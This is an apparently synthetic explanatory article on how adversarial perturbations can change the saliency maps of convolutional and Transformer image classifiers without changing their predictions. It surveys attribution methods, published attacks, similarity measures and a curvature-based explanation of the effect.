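# Fragility of saliency maps under adversarial perturbation in convolutional networks and Transformers

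## What is a saliency map, and when is it fragile?

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores that measure how much each pixel or patch of an image matters to a model's output. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the image, bright where the scores are high. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where people's eyes land first.) An attribution method is a procedure that computes a saliency map from a model and an input. Dozens exist, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every one relies on assumptions about what to compare the image with or how to divide credit for the result.

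Image classifiers sort pictures into classes such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A convolutional network does this by sliding small filters across the image, layer after layer. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them through a mechanism called attention. A small, deliberately chosen change to the image can rearrange a classifier's saliency map without changing the predicted class, and a map that can be altered this way is called fragile.

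### The class score and its gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. A network trained on the usual thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, produces a thousand scores. A last step, the softmax, converts these class scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods mostly use the scores rather than the probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for this in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, noting that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell.

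The image $x$ is a list of pixel values, and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$. The gradient $\nabla_x S_c(x)$ is a list of the same length. Its $i$-th entry, $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as pixel value $i$ increases and all the others stay fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one backward pass through the network (backpropagation, as used in training) computes the gradient for all of them.

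Simonyan and colleagues justify using the gradient to measure pixel importance by starting from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight measures how strongly its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image $x$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The approximation is only good near $x$, and the gradient may be quite different a short distance away.

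### Maps from gradients and backward passes

The simple gradient map takes the size of each slope and ignores its sign:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product equals the amount that pixel adds to the score.

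Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input:

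$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the IG score is $(2 - 0) \times ½ = 1$, the whole change in the output. IG scores always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). IG splits the credit evenly with baseline (0, 0) but gives it all to $x_2$ with baseline (1, 0).

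Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backwards through the network instead of integrating slopes. It starts with the class score as a stock of "relevance" at the output and shares each neuron's stock among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. If a neuron holds relevance 6 and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. DeepLIFT runs both the actual input and a reference input through the network, and credits each neuron according to how much its activation differs between the two. Its scores, like those of IG, sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that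 a common variant of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input in a network without bias terms whose units are ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, never goes back as far as the pixels. Each filter of a convolutional network produces a feature map, a coarse grid of activations. With $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $Z$ for the number of grid positions, the Grad-CAM map is

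$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then sums the weighted maps. A ReLU sets negative values in the sum to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes. In VGG and AlexNet, the resulting grid is only 14 × 14, so enlarging it to image size produces a blurry map without fine detail.

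The class $c$ in all these formulas does not guarantee different maps for different classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient method, gave nearly identical maps for the two animals, while Grad-CAM gave clearly different ones.

### Maps from attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer. In a common configuration, the model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and multiplies each by a learned matrix to get a vector, the patch's token. It puts one extra token, the class token, at the front and adds a learned position vector to each token. The 197 tokens then go through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" model. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from all tokens, and a small network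 then processes each token separately. Residual connections add each step's input to its output, so a token also keeps its earlier content. A linear classifier computes the class scores from the final class token alone.

An attention weight is the share that one token's representation takes from another. The weights form a 197 × 197 matrix whose rows each sum to one, and the Base model computes twelve such matrices in every layer, one per "head". Since the scores depend on the class token, its row in the last layer seems usable as a saliency map. A raw attention map is made by dropping the class token's own entry from that row, averaging over the heads, arranging the 196 remaining numbers as a 14 × 14 grid, and enlarging the grid.

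The trouble, as Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, point out, is that by the upper layers each token already holds information from many others, so a weight on a token is no longer a weight on the piece of input it started from. They trained a six-layer language model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the words of each sentence one at a time. Last-layer raw attention had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of the blanking. Their alternative, attention rollout, reached 0.71. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

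$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

The map is the class token's row of the matrix product. Each entry is a sum over all routes from a patch to the class token, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Neither raw attention nor rollout takes a class as input, so for a picture of a cat and a dog, each method gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps rollout anyway, on the grounds that it stays closest to how the model routes information.

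Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring the class back in. Their method, Transformer Attribution, replaces the matrix for each layer by

$$B^{(\ell)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\big)^+\Big]$$

and multiplies the layers as rollout does. $\nabla A^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient of the output for class $c$ with respect to the attention weights, and $R^{(\ell)}$ is the relevance of those weights under a modified LRP. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign drops negative values, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads. To test the maps, they masked the pixels of ImageNet photographs from the highest score to the lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower figure means that the map had found pixels the model needed. Transformer Attribution scored 17.0, rollout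 20.1, raw attention 24.0 and an adapted Grad-CAM 34.1. When they computed the maps for the true class instead of the predicted one, Transformer Attribution improved to 16.0, while LRP moved from 41.94 to 41.93. LRP depends on the class on paper; on this model it hardly did in practice.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, trace the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that two images no person could tell apart can receive different predictions. The perturbation budget limits the size of the alteration. Most often it caps the change to each pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute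 value among its entries. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of $\delta$ or the number of pixels that differ.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search inside a budget. From the original image it repeats one step:

$$x^{p+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{p} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{p})\big)\Big)$$

$J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel value that exceeds the budget back to its limit. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) uses typical settings: a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten steps. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, no value may change by more than 8 levels. Ten steps of 2 could change a value by 20 levels, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit. In an ordinary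 attack, $J$ is the classification error, and the attacker succeeds when the predicted class changes.

### The formal definition of fragility

Ghorbani and colleagues kept the budget and turned the goal around. Let $I(x)$ be the saliency map for image $x$ and $D$ a measure of distance between two maps. A prediction-preserving attack looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

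The map is fragile at $x$ if an $\varepsilon$ too small to see permits a large $D$. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by the sum of its scores, so dimming the whole map evenly doesn't change $D$. The second constraint requires only that the winning class stay the same, so it allows the model's confidence to fall from 95 to 55 per cent. Fragility depends on the combination of model, attribution method, image and distance measure, so the same network can have a fragile map under one method and a steadier one under another.

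The opposite of fragility is stability. Sarpong and Commey define it strictly, requiring a constant $L$ such that $\|I(x_1) - I(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$ for every pair of images. Stability differs from faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the model's output depends on. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable but would give no information about the model.

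The usual example of the harm is medical. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a saliency map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a classifier correctly labels a pathology image malignant and a clinician examines the highlighted section, perhaps to choose a biopsy site. If a second image looked the same and was also labelled malignant, but its map highlighted a different section, the clinician might biopsy the wrong place even though the classifier was accurate. If an attacker had made the second image, nobody could tell from the unchanged label. The scenario is hypothetical, but it only requires someone to act on the map and not just on the label.

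### Measures of similarity between maps

The definition does not specify $D$. Researchers use several measures of similarity, where a low value means a large change. An example with five pixels in a row shows how these measures differ.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Score after the attack | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps share. For k = 2, the top pixels are 1 and 2 before the attack and 2 and 4 after it, so the overlap is 0.50. Intersection over union divides the number of shared pixels by the number that occur in either set, which here is one out of three, or 0.33. The sets often consist of pixels above a threshold, such as the map's mean, which selects the same pixels in this example. Kurek and colleagues instead use intersection over union to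 compare a map with a ground-truth outline of the object. This tests whether the map highlights the object, but the highlighted pixels can change a good deal while staying within the outline.

Spearman correlation compares how two maps rank all the pixels. It equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the change in rank of pixel $i$ and $n$ is the number of pixels. The ranks in the example change by 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0 places, which gives 0.30. Pearson correlation uses the scores instead of the ranks. It is the covariance of the two maps' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is 0.27 in the example. Both correlations range from −1 to 1.

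Structural similarity comes from the comparison of photographs. It combines brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the results over the image. If the whole row counts as one window, and without the small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula is

$$\frac{2\mu\mu'}{\mu^2 + \mu'^2}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the means of the two maps, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ their variances, and cov their covariance. The means are equal, so the first factor is 1. The second is 0.23, lower than the Pearson figure because the attack also flattened the contrast of the map.

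The same change therefore scores anywhere from 0.23 to 0.50. For a clinician who looks only at the brightest region, top-k overlap most closely matches what goes wrong, though it can also drop sharply when a thin bright line shifts sideways by a single pixel, which hardly anyone would notice.

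## How can an image be altered to change the map but not the prediction?

An attacker can find an image that changes the map but not the prediction by using projected gradient descent to increase the change in the map. Ghorbani and colleagues developed this attack in 2017 and published it in 2019. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes it as the first adversarial attack on an explanation method. The attack changes only the image, but the attacker must have the network's weights, know which attribution method the user will run, and have the image in advance.

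### The iterative attack and its three objectives

With $D(x)$ for the distance between the map of an image $x$ and the map of the original image $x^0$, the attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the map of the current image and, from the map, the value of $D$.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Take one PGD step in the direction that increases $D$, and go back to the start with the new image.
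4. After the last round, discard every intermediate image whose predicted class differs from the original's. Of those that remain, keep the one with the largest $D$.

Only the final selection protects the prediction. While the search runs, the image may drift into another class and back again.

The search also takes a lot of computation. A gradient map already consists of derivatives, so computing the gradient of $D$ requires differentiating a second time. With Integrated Gradients using 100 points along the line from the baseline, each round differentiates 100 gradients, or 30,000 for a single image over 300 rounds.

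Top-k overlap has no useful gradient because it stays constant while the scores shift and then jumps when one pixel overtakes another. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore use three smoother quantities for $D$. In the table below, $I_i(x)$ is the score of pixel $i$ divided by the sum of all scores in the map. The last column applies each formula to the five-pixel map from the earlier comparison of similarity measures. Its scores were 8, 6, 3, 2, 1 before the attack and 4, 5, 3, 6, 2 after it.

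| Attack | Quantity the attacker increases | Five-pixel example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | $-\sum_{i \in B} I_i(x)$, where $B$ holds the k highest pixels of the original map | The share of pixels 1 and 2 falls from 0.70 to 0.45 |
| Mass-centre | $\lVert C(x) - C(x^0)\rVert_2$, where $C$ is the map's centre of mass | The centre moves from position 2.10 to 2.85 |
| Targeted | $\sum_{i \in A} I_i(x)$, where $A$ is a region the attacker chooses | The share of pixels 4 and 5 rises from 0.15 to 0.40 |

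The top-k attack reduces the importance of the pixels that originally had the most, regardless of where that importance goes. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by importance, as far as it can, on the reasoning that this point often catches a viewer's attention. The targeted attack moves importance to a region the attacker chooses. Ghorbani and colleagues tested it on a photograph that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, correctly classified as a trailer truck, choosing the cloud above the truck as the target region. By changing pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, they moved the highlighted area onto the cloud under all three attribution methods they tested, without changing the network's classification.

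### Why the attacker replaces the ReLUs

An attack on the simple gradient map would never leave its starting point if it were run literally on a ReLU network. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, so the gradient of the class score is constant within each linear piece. The map is therefore constant there too, and the gradient of $D$, which the attack follows, is zero.

A function of two pixels shows why following gradients can fail to find a change that alters the map but not the prediction. The score $S(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is the larger of the two pixel values. At (0.51, 0.50) the gradient map is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the credit. At (0.50, 0.51) the map is (0, 1). Changing each pixel by 0.01 has reversed the map but left the score at 0.51. The derivative of the map is zero at both points, so following gradients cannot reveal the crease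 at $x_1 = x_2$, where the map switches.

The solution is to search on a slightly different network. Softplus is a smooth curve that follows the ReLU closely but rounds off its corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus climbs gradually from 0 to 1 where the slope of the ReLU jumps, so its second derivative is positive everywhere. A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. In the example with $\beta = 10$, the map at (0.51, 0.50) becomes (0.525, 0.475), and the first pixel's score has a derivative of about 2.5 with respect to $x_1$ and −2.5 with respect to $x_2$. A top-k attack with k = 1 therefore lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, and one step of 0.01 moves the image to (0.50, 0.51). With the ReLU restored, the map at that point is (0, 1).

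The attacker replaces ReLU with softplus only to find the perturbation, and the user never sees the modified network. Ghorbani and colleagues mention this substitution in a footnote and report that the resulting images worked against the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used the same substitution and examined the choice of $\beta$, which involves a trade-off. At the point (0.60, 0.50), a little further from the crease, the derivative of the first pixel's score is about 2 for $\beta = 10$ but only 0.005 for $\beta = 100$. A high $\beta$ closely approximates the ReLU network but gives the attacker almost as little gradient to follow as before. A low $\beta$ provides a usable gradient further from the crease, but for a map that may differ from the real one. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better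 results by raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, though they found this inessential. On DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, they had to go from 30 to 300 because at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map. They saw no gain from raising $\beta$ for LRP, whose rules do not explicitly contain the second derivative of the ReLU.

### Results on SqueezeNet

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on a pre-trained SqueezeNet with 512 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those the network classified correctly. They attacked the simple gradient map, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients for 300 rounds with a step of 0.5. When no pixel may change by more than 8, a pixel reaches that limit after sixteen steps in one direction, so most of the 300 rounds revise earlier changes. For comparison, they also randomly raised or lowered every pixel by the full amount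 allowed.

The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. The top-k and mass-centre attacks both lowered the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation far more than random changes did.

Even random changes that were not aimed at the map left, on average, less than 30 per cent overlap among the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels at a budget of 8, under all three attribution methods. The pictures in the paper's appendix suggest that this noise reshuffled scores within small neighbourhoods without substantially changing the map's overall shape. Because the top 1,000 pixels make up only about 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, such small shifts are enough to lower the overlap. Saliency maps therefore seem less unstable than the low overlap alone would suggest, and an attacker may still be needed to change their overall shape.

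Ghorbani and colleagues found that the shift in a map's centre of mass matched their own impression of how much the map had changed better than overlap or rank correlation did. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes, though the top-k attack lowered overlap and rank correlation about as much.

Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack on every measure used. In a smaller test on 100 ImageNet images, the attack also succeeded against Deep Taylor Decomposition, which doesn't use gradients directly but passes relevance backwards through the network, much as LRP does.

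The attack had less effect on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their theory that images with more pixels have more fragile maps, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests also differed in other ways. They used a different network for CIFAR-10, which they had trained themselves to 73 per cent accuracy, and measured the overlap of the top 100 pixels. Those make up almost 10 per cent of such a small image, so two unrelated maps would share about 10 per cent of their top pixels by chance, against 2 per cent on ImageNet. The difference in fragility may well be real, but image size is only one of several possible causes.

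### Steering the map to an arbitrary target

The targeted attack on the truck could raise the scores within one region. Dombrowski and colleagues set out to dictate the whole map. They choose a target map $h^t$, which can be any picture, and look for an altered image $x_{adv}$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert h(x_{adv}) - h^t \big\rVert^2 + \gamma\, \big\lVert g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\big\rVert^2$$

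Here $h$ is the map and $g$ is the network's output, with one number for each class. The first term penalises any difference between the map and the target, the second penalises any change in the output, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Gradient descent on the pixels minimises the sum, with a correction after every step to keep each pixel value within the valid range.

Ghorbani and colleagues allowed the output to change as long as the predicted class stayed the same, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues held all the class outputs steady throughout the search. This makes the manipulation harder for someone monitoring the model's confidence to notice. However, Dombrowski and colleagues' loss has no fixed budget $\varepsilon$, and they checked afterwards how closely the altered image resembled the original.

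The main test used VGG-16, a convolutional network, and 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods:

- the simple gradient
- gradient times input
- Integrated Gradients
- Guided Backpropagation
- LRP
- Pattern Attribution, a variant of backpropagation that multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data

In each run, the researchers drew two photographs at random and altered one until its map resembled the other's. This took 500 steps for Integrated Gradients and 1,500 for the other methods. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat under all six methods. In another, the map of an ordinary photograph became a written message saying that it had been manipulated.

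The predicted class stayed the same in every case. The median change in the output, measured as the length of the difference between the class probability vectors for the original and altered images, was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods. Since the probabilities sum to one, a person reading the full list would barely have noticed the change.

Pearson correlations between the manipulated map and the target were mostly between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the method, while those between the altered and original photographs stayed around 0.99. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the gradient maps of ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, using 2,000 to 4,000 steps. They called the results comparable, although the correlations with the target were lower, at roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The attacker can therefore choose an arbitrary target but can only approximate it. This is probably enough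 to mislead a person, because a map with a correlation of 0.7 to a cat-shaped target still looks like a cat. The evidence is thinner for CIFAR-10, where they attacked only LRP maps, on a VGG-16 with about 92 per cent accuracy, and illustrated the outcome with two images.

The result changed what fragility could mean in practice. After the first attack one could still think of a fragile map as one that breaks up into noise, which an attentive user might spot. A map that neatly outlines the wrong object gives no such warning. (The same paper also offers a defence, which computes the map with a low $\beta$.)

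### One perturbation for many images

Both attacks optimise a new perturbation for every image. That rules out cases in which the attacker can't see the image beforehand, or in which the image keeps changing, as in a video feed. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would disturb the maps of most images. They maximise the average change over a set of $n$ training images:

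$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n D\big(I(x_i),\, I(x_i + \delta + Z)\big)\right]$$

$Z$ is a small amount of random noise that moves the search away from its starting point. With no perturbation, $D$ is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and the search cannot start.

Two methods search for a single perturbation that changes the maps of many images. UPI-Grad follows the gradient of the average change in the map, one batch of images at a time. UPI-PCA first finds, for each image, the direction in which a small change moves the map most. It then takes the first principal component of these directions, which is the single direction that lines up best with all of them. Because the calculation squares the alignment, opposite directions from two images reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

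The next table gives results for two convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The test images were not used to find the universal perturbations. Each value is the length of the difference between the old and new maps, divided by the length of the old map, so 0 means no change. All the perturbations have the same Euclidean length, about 3.9.

| Perturbation | VGG-16, simple gradient | VGG-16, Integrated Gradients | MobileNet, simple gradient | MobileNet, Integrated Gradients |
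|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.407 | 0.278 | 0.664 | 0.528 |
| Universal, aimed at the prediction | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.699 | 0.581 |
| Universal, aimed at the map (UPI-Grad) | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.719 | 0.676 |
| Made for each image (PGD) | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.754 |

For the simple gradient on VGG-16, the effect of the universal perturbation is about halfway between that of random noise and that of an attack made for each image, even though the same pattern is computed once and added to every image. On MobileNet, noise alone achieves 85 per cent of the individual attack's effect, which leaves much less room for improvement. How much an attack adds to plain noise evidently depends on the network, so a result without a noise baseline is not very informative.

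The figures also qualify the finding that Integrated Gradients is the hardest method to attack. On VGG-16, it resists random noise much better than the simple gradient does (0.278 vs. 0.407), but it loses most of that advantage when the attack is made for the individual image (0.749 vs. 0.777).

Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia's experiment is limited evidence about prediction-preserving attacks, because its objective places no condition on the predicted class and the reported dissimilarities measure only the map. A universal perturbation designed to cause misclassification changed the maps nearly as much as one designed to alter the maps. Some of the changed maps may therefore belong to images whose predictions also changed, and a changed map is expected for those images. They showed that one perturbation can change many maps, but not whether it can do so while preserving predictions as well as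 the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues does.

### A few pixels, or no access to the network

A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, whereas a limit on the change to each pixel lets the attacker alter all of them slightly. The simplest way to make PGD sparse is to keep only the largest changes after each step and reset the rest. In *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) compared their algorithm with PGD under a limit on the number of changed features. Their algorithm changed the maps more while altering fewer features, and the predictions stayed the same. They also hid the k most important features of an explanation by altering fewer than k input features. An attacker can therefore make a region disappear from the map without altering all of it, and a defender can't find the tampering by checking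 only the pixels whose scores fell.

The most serious practical restriction was the need for the network's weights, which a hospital or company that deploys a classifier may never release. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) removed this restriction with an evolutionary search called AttaXAI, which creates many random variants of an image, keeps those that score best on the attacker's objective, and varies them again. The search needs no gradients, so it works despite the flat pieces of a ReLU network and doesn't need softplus. AttaXAI steered several attribution methods to a specified map on VGG-16, MobileNet and Inception-v3, with images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The attacker still has to obtain a map for each variant, so the search would not work against a service that returns only a label.

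Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, argue that earlier attacks got too little attention because they required access to the model and many steps. Their attack takes one step and uses only the model's predictions and maps. It finds the class the model ranked second for the original image, takes another image that the model confidently assigns to that class, and faintly blends that image's most important pixels into the original. On ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, this changed the maps significantly more than random noise of the same strength. The changes are cruder than those of Dombrowski and colleagues because the attacker cannot choose what the new map shows.

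Other researchers have also used targeted attacks. *Focus-Shifting Attack* (Huang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) moves the highlighted area to a region the attacker chooses without changing the prediction, according to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026). Babadi and Karimipour do the same to CLIP, a Transformer-based model that matches images with text. They found that ordinary attacks on the prediction could not reproduce the shift, even with much larger budgets. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia had found such attacks nearly as disruptive as their own, but they counted any change in the map, whereas Babadi and Karimipour required it to move to a particular place. Disturbing a map is easy, and noise is sometimes enough, but moving it to a chosen region requires an attack designed to do so.

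The experiments from 2017 to 2023 used networks that are now old, and most used ImageNet, which Baniecki and Biecek count in 8 of 11 image studies. They list attacks that perturb an image to change its map on SqueezeNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, but none on a Vision Transformer.

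## Why can the map change when the output does not?

A class score is a single number, while its gradient has one entry for every pixel value, so the gradient can still vary greatly when the score is fixed. In the earlier two-pixel example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient switches from one pixel to the other at the crease $x_1 = x_2$. The table adds other attribution methods, evaluated at two points just either side of the crease.

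| | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.50, 0) | (0.50, 0) | (0.48, 0.02) |

Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a whole path, but this doesn't soften the flip when the baseline is zero, because the baseline itself lies on the crease. The paths to the two points then run entirely on opposite sides of the crease. From the baseline (0.50, 0), both paths start on the same side, and the second crosses over only in its last 2 per cent, so the map hardly changes. With a zero baseline, a ReLU network without bias terms always behaves like the first case, because its gradient is constant along the line from zero to the image and Integrated Gradients reduces to gradient times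 input. Networks with biases have creases that miss the zero image, so averaging may soften the flip.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, use the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ to prove that Integrated Gradients can jump at a crease. At the points $(1, 1+s)$ and $(1, 1-s)$ the output is $s$. With a zero baseline, the first pixel scores −1 at one point and +1 at the other, however small $s$ is. Completeness does not prevent this jump because it constrains only the sum of the scores, and at both points a large positive score and a large negative one nearly cancel.

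### The Hessian argument

For a smooth network, such as one with softplus in place of ReLU, two approximations describe what a small perturbation $\delta$ does to the score and to the gradient:

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $\partial^2 S/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. An attacker wants the first-order change in the score to be near zero and the change in the gradient, $H\delta$, to be large. Setting the first-order change in the score to zero imposes one linear condition on $\delta$. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, that leaves 150,527 independent directions, and the gradient map is stable only if $H\delta$ is small in all of them.

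The softplus version of the two-pixel maximum, with $\beta = 10$, shows that the score and its gradient can change separately. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0.50, 0.50). Raising both pixels by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01 and leaves the gradient unchanged. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 and lowering the second by the same amount changes the gradient to (0.55, 0.45) but raises the score by only 0.0005.

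In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient map is the same for every image, so an attack can change the map only if the model is non-linear, as Ghorbani and colleagues note. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero or undefined everywhere, so the approximation applies only to the softplus network that the attacker substitutes for it. In the real network, the same change in the gradient occurs in sudden jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, and images close to a boundary are the most vulnerable.

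### Does the effect grow with the number of pixels?

Ghorbani and colleagues used the Hessian to argue that larger images have more fragile maps. Their model is a single unit, $S = \varphi(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $\varphi$ a non-linear function. The change in the score of pixel $i$, relative to its original size, is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{\varphi''(w\cdot x)}{\varphi'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta$$

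If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible value of $w\cdot\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If preprocessing and training keep the Euclidean length of $w$ roughly fixed, say at 1, and the weights are equal in magnitude, that sum is about $\sqrt d$ for $d$ pixel values. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image, a sevenfold increase.

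The one-unit model cannot produce the attack it was meant to explain. The right-hand side of the formula does not contain $i$, so every pixel's score changes by the same factor and the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Dividing each map by its sum, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, removes the change. This holds for large perturbations too, since the gradient of a single unit is always a multiple of $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that in this model the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most.

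It takes at least two units to change the relative scores. The gradient is then a mixture of two weight patterns in proportions that depend on the image:

$$\nabla S = v_1\varphi'(w_1\cdot x)\,w_1 + v_2\varphi'(w_2\cdot x)\,w_2$$

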